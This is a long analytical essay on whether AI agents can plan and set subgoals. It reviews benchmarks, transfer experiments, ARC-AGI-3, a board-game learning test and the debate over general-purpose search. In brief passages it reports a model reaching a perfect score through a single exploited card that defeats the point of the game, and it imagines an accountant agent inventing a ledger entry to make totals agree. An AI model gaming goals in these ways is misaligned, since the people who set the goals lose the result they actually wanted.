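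The two versions also differ in more than the clarity of their instructions. The median task in the new one takes a person about 1.6 hours instead of two minutes, and more of the tasks involve several applications. In a cleaner experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues kept the GDPval tasks the same but removed part of the context, and performance got worse. This shows that missing context matters, but not that agents are bad at setting subgoals, because even a perfect planner may be unable to find out what the client wants if it can't ask.

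It is tempting to explain the large gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index in the same way. In 2025, the best model matched or beat experts on 47.6 per cent of GDPval's tasks, while the best agent completed 2.5 per cent of the freelance projects. But the freelance projects also came with full instructions. The professional who had done each project supplied the brief and files, and Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required contact with a client or work in a team. The two tests differ in several other ways:

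- *Length.* GDPval's tasks take an expert seven hours on average, compared with 28.9 hours for the freelance projects.
- *Kind of work.* Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web research and administration. The freelance projects include much more design, animation and audio work, which an agent often has to inspect in specialised software.
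- *Grading.* GDPval's graders rank two pieces of work. For the freelance projects, evaluators decide whether a client would accept the AI's version, so one corrupt file can be enough to fail it.
- *Choice of occupations.* GDPval favours occupations with large total pay, and the Remote Labor Index takes what people sell on freelance platforms.

Neither test shows much about how agents handle work that nobody has specified, because GDPval provides the context and the Remote Labor Index excludes projects where a freelancer would have to get that context from the client.

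These comparisons don't show why agents do worse on unclear tasks. Reinforcement learning needs tasks that can be graded, and clearly specified tasks are usually easy to grade, so agents have practised them much more than unclear ones. Agents may do worse on unclear tasks because such work requires an ability they lack, as the open-ended view holds, or because developers haven't yet built enough practice tasks of that kind. Comparing clear and unclear tasks on which a model had practised equally would help distinguish these explanations, but developers seldom publish what their models practised on.

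### Does longer work mean harder work?

If agents struggled mainly with long chains of steps, they should do worse on projects that take people longer. METR's best-known measure of progress, the *time horizon*, depends on this relationship. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has an even chance of completing. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) uses a formula that can be written as

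odds of failure = e^(β × log₂(t / h)),

where t is the time a person takes, h is the model's horizon, and β measures how strongly length predicts failure. With METR's average β of about 0.6, each doubling of the length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8. A model with a horizon of two hours would complete about 35 per cent of four-hour tasks and 23 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

By mid-2025, METR had estimated horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more for software, mathematics contests and science questions. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, though they were growing about as fast. METR expected horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. These figures are old, but they show that a horizon measured on software can't be applied to an office job without a separate test.

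The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects in the Remote Labor Index by how long the professional had worked on them and found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with length. Current models still can't do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game, yet they take minutes to do other work that takes a person hours, such as digital art or coding. Even the best model had only 38 successes, so a weak relationship between length and success could have gone unnoticed, but the results don't show the steady fall in success that a time horizon requires.

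The two results are compatible if length matters only when the steps depend on each other. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has about an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row, and a one-in-four chance of completing 138. METR suggests that this kind of compounding may explain why length predicts difficulty in some tests. It excludes long tasks that people could split into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. The tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0* are also chains of dependent steps, and completion falls towards zero on the longest ones.

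Working hours measure such chains poorly in other kinds of work. An illustrator may spend two days on strokes that an image model produces at once, while an agent can fail a ten-minute job because it can't hear the difference between two notes. METR found that some other measures of task size also predicted performance poorly. Models were hardly worse at answering questions about long videos than about short ones, probably because the number of facts they had to find didn't grow with the video. The price of a freelance coding job didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

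Even in software, task length leaves much of the variation in AI performance unexplained. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Extending an AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

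The flat line on the Remote Labor Index is modest evidence that poor planning isn't the main thing holding agents back in freelance work. Poor planning should hurt more in a long project, which has more decisions and more chances to lose track of the goal. Missing skills would produce something closer to the flat line, because an agent that can't use a 3D modelling program fails at small and large jobs alike. Wang and colleagues measured length in steps instead of hours and found that success at software engineering falls sharply as steps increase. Planning may therefore matter more in fields where agents already have most of the skills.

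### One factor behind many scores

Despite this unevenness, models that do better on one test tend to do better on others. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, using a correlation that equals 1 when the rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

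Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to models' benchmark scores. This method first finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. That sum captured about half the variation and gave every benchmark in the paper's main table a positive weight of roughly similar size, so it looks like a measure of general capability.

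This finding is about how models compare with each other, not how one model's performance varies across occupations. A model could rank first in every field while scoring 85 per cent in one and 25 per cent in another. The general factor is therefore consistent with the uneven results from Agents' Last Exam, and an employer can't infer from it that an agent good at bookkeeping can also plan a marketing campaign.

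The general factor also does not prove transfer, where training on some tasks improves performance on others. Suppose that training a model in accounting does not improve its legal work, and vice versa. A laboratory wants to sell to both professions, so it adds a thousand new training tasks in each field before every release. Its first model scores 30 per cent in accounting and 20 in law, the second 50 and 40, and the third 70 and 60. The two scores are perfectly correlated, so a single factor explains all the variation, even though no transfer has occurred.

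Companies might be improving AI at each kind of task separately. Epoch AI calls this the "contingent" explanation, and gives buying training data for each field as an example. In the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability improves performance on tasks that have little in common on the surface. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) still lists which explanation is right as an open question.

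Comparing models released years apart also inflates the correlations. Epoch AI points out that such models differ on almost any task, so their scores on two benchmarks will tend to correlate even if the benchmarks measure unrelated abilities. Correlations across models released in the same month, by companies that spent similar amounts, would be more informative.

The second component in Epoch AI's analysis slightly favours the contingent explanation. It separates models that are relatively good at agent tasks from those that are relatively good at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models were at the agent end and several OpenAI models, including GPT-5, were at the other. This matches Anthropic's emphasis on coding agents at the time, and suggests that a model's strengths depend partly on what its developer chose to work on. But the component was only borderline significant.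 Models' improvement at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI keeps secret also counts against the contingent explanation, because developers are unlikely to have trained on that game.

The fixed-list view would hold if the contingent explanation were true and laboratories kept paying for practice in every field. Scores would then keep rising together while the money lasted, even if models had no general ability to set subgoals. If the deep explanation were true, the list would matter much less, because a model could become useful in occupations for which nobody had built a practice task. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers have to train a model in some fields and test it in fields left out of its training.

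## Does training on some tasks improve performance on others?

Benchmark scores alone can't show whether transfer happens, but researchers can test for it by controlling what a model practises.

### What a clean experiment needs

To test whether training an agent to reconcile accounts makes it better at reviewing contracts, a laboratory has to know everything the agent trained on, because a few hundred contracts among the accounting papers would spoil the result. It also has to decide how far the held-out domain, here contracts, should be from the training. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) distinguish transfer within a domain, such as from shopping on Amazon to shopping on eBay, from transfer across domains, such as from shopping to mathematics. They add that much of the evidence for generalisation from reinforcement learning concerns transfer within a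 domain. Success on eBay may show only that the two shops belong to one task family, which is consistent with the view that paid work requires only mastery of a finite set of task types.

Finally, the laboratory needs a comparison model. Suppose the agent's score on contracts rises from 30 to 38 after it practices accounting. A second copy of the same starting model spends equally long on crossword puzzles, and its contracts score rises to 36. Then only two of the eight points come from accounting. The other six come from something almost any practice teaches, such as giving an answer in the required format.

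Training a model on some tasks can also make it worse at others. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training environments, calls this interference and attributes it to conflicts between the tasks' objectives.

### One environment at a time

Liu and colleagues used four simulated environments: an online shop, household chores, a science laboratory, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from 2024, with reinforcement learning in one environment and tested it in the other three. They then compared its performance with that of the same model before this training. They repeated every run three times.

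The starting model almost never succeeded in the science laboratory, so reinforcement learning had nothing to reward there. Liu and colleagues therefore first had it imitate expert demonstrations from the laboratory, mixed with its own attempts at the shop and the chores. From that common starting point, the results were as follows (the last column is a calculation from their success rates):

| Training environment | Success there, before and after | Average change in the other three |
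|---|---|---|
| Household chores | 21.9% → 82.5% | −6.7 points |
| Online shop | 38.3% → 67.0% | −4.7 points |
| Sokoban | 14.1% → 49.8% | −3.7 points |
| Science laboratory | 18.0% → 38.2% | −2.2 points |

Training made every model much better at the tasks it was trained on and worse, on average, at the others. Across these runs and a second set that skipped the demonstrations, 16 of the 18 scores outside the training environment fell. These results suggest that training an 8-billion-parameter model on one kind of work doesn't make it better at work in general.

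The losses also weren't consistently smaller between similar tasks. The science laboratory involves much the same handling of objects as the household chores, yet training on chores cut success in the laboratory from 18.0 to 10.0 per cent, a larger fall than training on Sokoban or the shop caused. A developer listing task families therefore can't rely on how similar two tasks look to predict whether training on one will help with the other.

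Liu and colleagues suggest that two properties of a training environment limit the damage to performance on other tasks: how much information the agent has to read at each step, and how complex the planning is. They measured the first in characters. The chores had 1,572 characters per step, and the other environments had between 2,851 and 3,114. They measured planning complexity by the average number of steps in an attempt, which was highest in Sokoban and the laboratory. If practice at planning carried over to other work better than practice at anything else, that would matter for the dispute about subgoals.

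But the measure of planning is weak. Liu and colleagues stopped each attempt after 50 steps and counted every failure as 50 steps, so the average depends mostly on how often the model failed. At Sokoban it failed about 86 per cent of the time, and those failures account for about 43 of the 44 steps in the average. Ranking the four environments by "planning complexity" gives the same order as ranking them by the starting model's failure rate. Training on tasks the model finds hard may therefore do less damage for reasons unrelated to planning. Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative, and four environments can hardly support a stronger claim.

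They tested the effect of the amount of information directly by adding irrelevant details to half of the practice attempts, such as a wall's colour or a kitchen monitor showing a shopping page. This raised the combined scores in the other environments by 33.4 per cent after training on the shop, 7.0 per cent after the chores and 5.7 per cent after Sokoban, but the combined scores remained below those of the starting model. Only one of the nine individual scores rose above its starting level. Success at household chores increased from 21.9 to 25.8 per cent after training in the cluttered shop, which is transfer in the strict sense, though one case in nine could be luck.

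Written reasoning made more difference. In the runs without demonstrations, a model trained on household chores scored 73.0 per cent on chores when it reasoned step by step and 77.0 per cent when it produced only actions. In the shop, the model that reasoned scored 15.2 per cent and the model that produced only actions scored 0.8 per cent. Someone who saw only the chore scores would have chosen the model that did much worse in the shop. However, the models trained without reasoning were also tested without it, so part of the gap may come from how they worked during the test rather than from what they had learned.

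### Many environments at once

Companies train the agents they sell in more than one environment, and wider training gives better results. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected 92,000 questions with checkable answers in six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a program or process will do) and tables. They trained Qwen models on one domain at a time and on a mixture, then tested them on all six. Training on other domains readily improved the models' performance in mathematics, code and science. Their performance in logic, simulation and tables improved much only with training in the same domain.

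Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the text that the models first learned to imitate, in which mathematics, code and science are common and the other three areas are rarer. Practice in one area may then bring out knowledge that a model already has in another, without teaching it anything new there. If so, an agent's practice on other office work should help it with ordinary bookkeeping, which many textbooks cover, but much less with one firm's peculiar way of recording rebates.

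Huan and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* that models kept more of their other abilities when they learned mathematics by reinforcement learning than by imitating worked solutions.

The closest thing to a test on office agents comes from *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), for which the Chinese company DeepSeek had an AI agent build 1,827 artificial environments with 4,417 tasks that were hard to solve but easy to check. One task was to plan a three-day trip without repeating a city, hotel or restaurant, and with a meal budget that depended on the price of the hotel. DeepSeek's previous model solved only 12 per cent of a sample of these tasks.

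DeepSeek then trained a model with reinforcement learning on the artificial tasks alone and tested it on three benchmarks of tool use, including one in which an agent serves customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. None of the benchmarks' tools or environments had appeared in the training. The model did substantially better than before this training. A related model whose reinforcement learning covered only programming and web search did not improve on these benchmarks.

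This is real transfer to unfamiliar tools, and it fits Barnett and colleagues' expectation that broad training produces adaptable models. The comparison with the sister model shows that not just any reinforcement learning would have produced the gain, which a simple before-and-after comparison could not show. But the artificial tasks may have helped either because they were so varied or because calling a trip planner's tools is a lot like calling an airline's. If the similarity explains the gain, DeepSeek had trained the model on a large family of tasks, "carry out a request using documented tools", that included the benchmarks. An experiment that held the number of tasks constant while varying the number of environments would help to separate the two explanations.

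DeepSeek's model is also much larger than the one Liu and colleagues used, so the difference in their results can't be attributed to breadth alone.

### Learning to combine skills

On the recombination view, an accountant who can read a contract, add up purchases and calculate 2 per cent must also be able to do these things in an order that nobody taught. This ability is more specific than transfer between domains, and researchers have disagreed about whether reinforcement learning can give it to a model.

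Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a sceptical answer in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They let models attempt each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. If a model has a probability p of success on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Yue and colleagues found that, given enough attempts, models without reinforcement learning caught up with models trained with it and often overtook them. They concluded that the training made models find their existing solutions more reliably but did not extend the range of problems they could solve. For example, a model that solves a problem 5 per cent of the time has a 99.4 per cent chance of solving it at least once in a hundred attempts. Reinforcement learning might raise its success rate to 50 per cent, which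 is very useful, but the model could already solve the problem.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) replied with a cleaner design in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They invented functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names, so that no model could have met them in its reading. Suppose f reverses a word and g repeats its first letter. Then g turns "cat" into "ccat", and f(g("cat")) is "tacc". Their experiment had two stages:

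1. Llama-3.1-8B learned each function separately, with the definition in front of it, by imitating its own correct answers.
2. The definitions disappeared and only the names remained. One copy of the model got reinforcement learning on single functions, and another on pairs such as f(g(x)). The only feedback was whether the final string was right.

The copy that practised pairs could handle pairs it had never seen and chains of three or more functions, although its success fell as the chains got longer. Neither the copy that practised single functions nor a model that learned from the same pairs by imitation improved much on chains. On the hardest chains, allowing more attempts widened the lead of the copy that practised pairs, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues had seen. Yuan and colleagues argue that the earlier tests mostly used problems that didn't require a new combination.

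The ability also carried over to a different kind of problem, the game Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target number. Practice at combining string functions improved a model's performance at the game, provided that it already knew the basic arithmetic steps it had to combine.

A model can therefore learn from a limited set of examples how to combine skills, and use that ability elsewhere, as the recombination view requires. The same results are a problem for a strict version of the fixed-list view. Bricken thought developers could spoon-feed a model every task, but the copy that learned every function one by one still couldn't combine them. Developers would also have to train the model on combinations, but not on all of them, which makes the approach affordable.

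The string problems are easier than the odd month in one important way. The question states which functions to apply and in what order, so the model has to carry out an unfamiliar plan but doesn't have to devise it. An accountant in that position would have instructions to get the contract, find the rebate clause and calculate 2 per cent. Countdown is more like the odd month, since the player must choose the steps. But it has only a few numbers and four operations, and the player can see at once whether they have reached the target.

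*OMEGA* (2025) uses mathematics problems generated from templates to test models in three ways, which almost match the three views of work. Models face harder versions of problems they trained on, problems that combine two skills they learned separately, and problems that require an unconventional method because the familiar one is far too slow. After reinforcement learning, Qwen models improved markedly on the harder versions, only a little on the combinations, and hardly at all on the problems that required a new method.

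Frontier models have since gone far beyond this. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. Such results make it hard to maintain that language models can only repeat methods they have practised, but they don't show what training produced the ability. OpenAI attributes Astra's performance to a combination of pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment research. It also mentions "targeted training for professional environments", so a rise in Astra's score on office work can't be attributed to its mathematics. Companies keep secret how they train the large models that best show what AI can do, so the best evidence on how transfer works comes from small models whose training is known.

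### Games without instructions

If researchers don't know what a model practised, they can still test it on something it is unlikely to have seen. ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the ARC Prize foundation, consists of small turn-based games with coloured grids and no instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the four abilities that the games' designers wanted to test: exploring, building a model of how the game works, setting goals, and planning. The player isn't told what counts as winning and has to work out what to aim for from very little feedback. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles, and found that people can solve all of them.

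Frontier models scored under 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 when it appeared in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two of them failed. In one game, Opus 4.7 concluded early on that it faced a kind of progress timer and spent its opening moves clicking on that basis, so its subgoals served the wrong goal. GPT-5.5 produced better hypotheses but didn't settle on one. It identified a mirror in another game, then considered whether the game was Tetris, Frogger or Pong, and never fixed on a goal that its subgoals could serve.

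The scores then rose very fast, and they depended heavily on the harness, the software that passes moves and messages between the model and the game:

| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The GPT-6.2 Astra figures come from ARC Prize and are quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard harness, so the progress isn't confined to one company.

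These gaps of 25 to 37 points would mean little if the adapted harness gave the model hints. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the changes. The standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after every move and keeps only a record of its moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness also drops the oldest moves. The adapted harness keeps the reasoning and summarises the record when it gets too long.

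The harness supplied memory but no goals, rules or tools. Memory matters because a subgoal is of little use to someone who can't remember what it was for. If the accountant woke each morning with a list of the emails sent so far but no idea why they were sent, a message to the warehouse about a delivery in March could have been meant to explain the credit or to settle an invoice. The accountant would have to work out the whole case again before sending the next email. OpenAI saw GPT-5.6 Sol similarly interpret the game from scratch at every turn, and it spent less time thinking once it could see its earlier thoughts.

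Memory affected GPT-6 Astra's scores more than reasoning effort did. ARC Prize ran the model at six levels of reasoning, from "none" to "max". Scores ranged from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent with the adapted harness and from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent with the standard one. ARC Prize still reports both sets of scores because it thinks a truly general AI should be able to choose for itself what to write down.

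With the adapted harness, Astra also used fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that a frontier model tends either not to understand a game or, once it does, to play it about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games.

In a separate trial with a harness that let it run code, Astra wrote its own software for each game. For a maze with guards, it decided on its own how to divide the problem. It first wrote a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols, and compared its predictions with what happened.

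Someone who holds the fixed-list view could reply that working out an unfamiliar puzzle game is itself a task family, in which the AI tries each control, notes what changes, guesses the rule and tests the guess. OpenAI's announcement doesn't list the games that Astra practised on, and ARC Prize has published 25 demonstration games that any developer can use. Practice on such games may well explain some of the rise. But trying controls and testing guesses is a method for finding out what to aim at and how to get there. An AI that has learned this method can set subgoals in games its developers never saw, even if it learned the method from other games.

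It is less clear how far this extends beyond games. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. A designer built a solution into each game, and the same move in the same position always has the same effect. But the merged supplier's billing office may give two different answers to the same question, and there may be no document that explains the credit.

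### Getting better with practice

A new employee may do badly in the first month and well in the tenth. Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether AI can also improve with experience, using Earthborne Rangers, a board game about exploring a wilderness. The game is obscure, so models probably haven't memorised it, and it consists almost entirely of cards, so trouble interpreting images shouldn't affect the results much. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play one round of the part that Epoch AI uses. The player can achieve up to 21 objectives.

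Unlike in ARC-AGI-3, the model gets the rulebook, but it lacks a good strategy. It plays the game many times, keeps notes, and is told that only the last few games count.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 games. All three stayed far below an expert's 20 objectives. Newer models did better than older ones only because they started higher.

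The models' main mistake was a failure of instrumental reasoning. They neglected staying healthy, which earns nothing in itself but is necessary for everything else in the game. Injuries remove cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert first deals efficiently with whatever is causing the damage and then pursues the objectives, losing about 0.6 cards a turn and getting about 15 turns a day. A player who moves at random loses 3.5 cards a turn and gets 5.3 turns. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a turn and got 7.7 turns, because they often rushed at the objectives and ignored the threats.

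The models also experimented too little. There are 32 basic types of deck, and a good one may let them complete twice as many objectives as a bad one. Most of the games didn't count, so they could try different decks without penalty, but they mostly stuck with a few.

Epoch AI then gave the models a guide containing all the advice that one experienced player could think of. The guide helped them complete between 2 and 3.5 more objectives, and a more detailed guide later had a larger effect. The models therefore had trouble carrying out steps that someone else had chosen, as well as choosing the right ones themselves. Epoch AI took its results as evidence that AI was still fairly limited by what it had trained on, but noted that developers could probably fix this weakness by training on similar games.

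That picture was out of date by the autumn. *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Epoch AI's page for the test, reports that since GPT-6 Astra came out, frontier models have on average done better than the median human player and have occasionally matched the best. The 15 human recruits, two of whom dropped out early, played for up to 60 hours under nearly the same conditions as the models, and the best achieved all 21 objectives.

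According to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page listing that researcher's work, Astra's first success came partly from exploiting a single card that lets a player avoid most of the trouble with injuries and travel. With it, Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts. Earlier models had used the card without exploiting it this way, though the best human player had recognized its potential. Epoch AI considers the approach legitimate, but it banned the card to measure skill at the whole game rather than the discovery of one trick. An employer may face the same problem when an agent reaches a goal in a way that defeats the purpose of setting it.

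A high score may reflect skill the model had from the start rather than learning during play, so Epoch AI compares two runs. In one, the model plays ten games and is scored on the better of the last two. In the other, it plays only two games, with no practice first. The difference between the scores measures the benefit of the extra practice. At the end of July, it was zero or negative. By October, Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other frontier models gained two or three.

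The newest results go further. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Fable 5.2 and two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon, now get much better in the course of ten games, which no earlier model had done. The comparison with people is a little rough because people can't forget the game and start again, so Epoch AI compares their last two games with their own first two. The human players knew that those early games didn't count, which may have made their improvement look larger than it was. If so, the models are even closer to matching people's improvement than the scores indicate.

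The test may also understate what models can learn. An outside audit in July found that the models' notes contained unresolved contradictions and were filled with irrelevant anecdotes. The auditors suggested making the models reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI refused because it considers keeping useful notes part of the ability it wants to measure.

These gains bear on Patel's objection that nobody will pay for a training run for every small detail of every job. The models that improved at Earthborne Rangers did so by writing down what had worked, with no change to their weights. A model assisting a biologist could record how one laboratory prepares its slides in the same way, at almost no cost. However, ten games give a model little time to learn. Epoch AI also tried runs of 18 games, but the additional games made little difference, so it dropped those runs in September, before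 the models that learn best had appeared.

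## Does useful AI have to contain general-purpose search?

Test scores rarely show whether an agent planned its way to an answer or had practised something similar in training. But several theorists argue that an AI that does sufficiently varied work well must contain general-purpose search, because such work keeps raising problems that nobody prepared for and no store of responses can cover them all.

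The strength of this claim depends on what counts as search. johnswentworth defines search by its input, a goal, and its output, a plan. Current models return workable plans for such a wide range of goals that they largely meet this definition, whatever happens inside them. Ivan Vendrov, a critic of the argument, uses a narrower definition, under which a program searches to the extent that it lists possible actions and evaluates their consequences. In the online exchange *Does it need to be either "pure search" or "no search"?*, he agrees that this is a matter of degree, with a program that tries one path after another near one end and a thermostat near the other. Most of the disagreement is about this narrower kind of search.

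### Rules of thumb that work for any goal

The man in johnswentworth's essay did most of the things on his list only once, yet did them decently. This is puzzling, because efficient search needs rules of thumb to narrow the options, and rules of thumb tend to be specialised. Straight-line distance helps a driver find a route but is no use for moderating an online debate. If every new goal required new rules of thumb, general-purpose search would amount to another fixed list of specialised methods.

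Part of johnswentworth's answer is that a planner can generate rules of thumb by *relaxing* a problem. It ignores most of the constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses the solution as a guide to the full one. In a maze, ignoring the walls leaves a straight line to the exit. If the planner has already found a 20-step route, it can drop another path that has taken 12 steps and would need at least 10 more even without walls, because walls can only make the rest longer.

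The accountant can do the same with the credit. If everyone involved were still available, the easiest way to explain it would be to ask the purchasing manager who agreed to it. Because that manager has retired, the accountant has to find something else that records the agreement. That suggests looking for the old contract, a subgoal that wasn't in the office manual.

Rules of thumb also depend more on the surroundings than on the goal. Someone with a full calendar should look for a free slot first, whether they are planning a meeting or a holiday. An accountant who knows which departments keep which records can use that knowledge to settle a dispute, prepare a budget or investigate a fraud.

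This is a good explanation of how search can be both general and efficient. But Leon Lang, commenting on the essay, points out that "relax the problem" isn't a clear instruction unless one already has some understanding of the problem. An accountant who relaxed the requirement for evidence would plan to post an entry for the missing amount. The explanation also shows only that such a planner is possible, and training might still produce something else.

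### Would training find it?

johnswentworth expects training to find general-purpose search because training favours compact solutions. The fewer weights a solution needs, the more of the other weights can vary without spoiling it. Imagine a network of ten weights, each with ten possible values. A solution that fixes four of them works in a million settings, whereas one that fixes seven works in only a thousand, so training is more likely to come across the first. If the training problems vary enough, a planner should take up less room than a separate response to each problem. The planner can also call itself on subproblems, which saves more room.

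Vendrov disputes the link between training and compactness. He thinks common training methods favour small weights, which isn't the same as favouring programs with short descriptions. In 2022 he argued that if most weights were free to vary, developers should have been able to shrink a model such as GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice they managed a factor of about two before performance dropped dramatically. Lucius Bushnaq replied that having half the weights free is already a lot. He also described calculations suggesting that training favours networks with fewer independent features, which would make the two kinds of simplicity roughly equivalent.

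Models with 8 billion weights have since outperformed GPT-3, which had 175 billion, on most standard tests. This weakens Vendrov's example, but not decisively. Developers trained the smaller models from scratch on far more text, so the results don't show that GPT-3 itself contained a much smaller program.

His stronger objection is that search can take too long. A program that plays chess by trying every line to the end is very short, but it would never finish. A standard language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each word or part of a word it produces. Within that limit, a large collection of direct responses may play better than a short program that runs out of time, so compactness alone doesn't favour search.

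Saparov and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*. They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to find paths through graphs, which are sets of connected points. With suitable training data, the models learned to search by working out in parallel which points could be reached from each point, with each layer extending the range. But the models had more difficulty learning the task as the graphs grew, and neither adding weights nor having the models write out intermediate steps solved this.

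johnswentworth's points about relaxation changed Vendrov's mind to a considerable extent, because they show how search can be cheap enough to be worth its cost. He still thought that the advantage of reusing one process on subproblems applied only to networks that feed their results back into themselves, which the popular language models of 2022 didn't do internally. Reasoning models now write out intermediate thoughts and read them before continuing. This lets the same weights work on a subproblem many times, so the limit on each step no longer limits the whole plan. Saparov and colleagues' results are a warning that writing things down doesn't guarantee good search, but they come from models far smaller than those that companies sell.

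Thane Ruthenis pointed out that agents often face situations they couldn't have memorised responses to. This is a reason to expect search, independent of compactness. If training penalises failure in those situations, it selects directly against systems that only memorise. johnswentworth agreed that his essay had missed this. But the argument depends on what the training contains. A developer who trains a model on one familiar task family after another creates little of this selection pressure. Yuan and colleagues' model, for example, barely learned to combine string functions when it was trained on them one at a time.

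### Jobs with too little data

Richard Ngo, who was a researcher at OpenAI when Daniel Filan interviewed him in 2022, distinguishes AI that developers optimise for each task from AI that handles new tasks by generalising from earlier experience, which he regards as parts of a spectrum. He thinks the first approach could achieve a lot, perhaps automating most tasks in medicine, law and mathematics if developers could gather the right data. But he doubts that it would produce a good chief executive, because developers would have too little data. There are few chief executives to learn from, and no simulator reproduces everything their decisions depend on: the industry, the company's culture, its competitors and how all of these will change over decades.

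In the interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo says more generally that a system can get by with memorised rules of thumb in a narrow domain, but not when it has to work over long periods, in many environments or from little data.

Ngo's argument is much stronger for chief executives than for bookkeepers, whose work leaves millions of similar records. It also supports transfer more directly than it supports search. A new chief executive may handle a crisis by recognising that it resembles one from an earlier job, without comparing many plans. Ngo sees no fundamental difference between reasoning and recognising patterns. He also thinks it would be hard for a network to learn a method such as Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by trying many possible continuations. An AI that learned to generalise from other work might therefore meet his requirement while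 searching very little.

### Work defined by its outcome

In *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen (2024) make the most detailed case that some tasks require planning towards a goal. Their "hard tasks" have very many possible sequences of actions, few of which succeed. These tasks require diverse skills and present obstacles unlike earlier ones. The person setting the task can describe the result but not the steps, as when someone asks for a cake without giving a recipe.

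Barnett and Gillen define a goal that concerns only outcomes with a condition that can be written as

MI(a; g | s) ≤ ε.

Here a stands for the agent's early actions, s for the relevant state of the world some time later, and g for whether the agent achieved the goal. MI is mutual information, which measures how much we learn about one thing by knowing another, and ε is a small number. The condition means that once we know the later state, we learn almost nothing more about whether the agent achieved the goal by also knowing its early actions.

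Little office work fits this condition exactly. If the accountant's only goal were to make two totals agree, an invented entry would be as good as a real one, but an employer also cares how the accountant made them agree. Barnett and Gillen allow for such constraints, comparing them to the rules of chess, which limit how a player may reach checkmate. They argue that the outcome still drives most of the problem-solving.

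Their central claim is that an AI can't have memorised a strategy for every obstacle, so it has to work out strategies as obstacles arise. This would also take less computation than preparing every strategy in advance. Suppose that 30 kinds of complication can affect an account. There are 4,060 possible combinations of three complications and 142,506 of five. A single office will meet only a few of these, so most strategies prepared in advance would go unused.

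The calculation is different for a company that sells one model to many offices, because a combination of problems that is rare in one office may come up often across all of them. The model also may not need a separate response to each combination, since the office manual's three methods already cover any combination of problems that they can handle one at a time. Barnett and Gillen's claim therefore requires new kinds of obstacles, such as the credit that nobody can explain.

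They also argue that an AI that has overcome a hundred obstacles while pursuing a goal can probably overcome another "in roughly the same reference class". That is reasonable, but a task family is also a reference class. An AI with one good procedure for the whole family would overcome the next obstacle too, so its success wouldn't show that it had planned.

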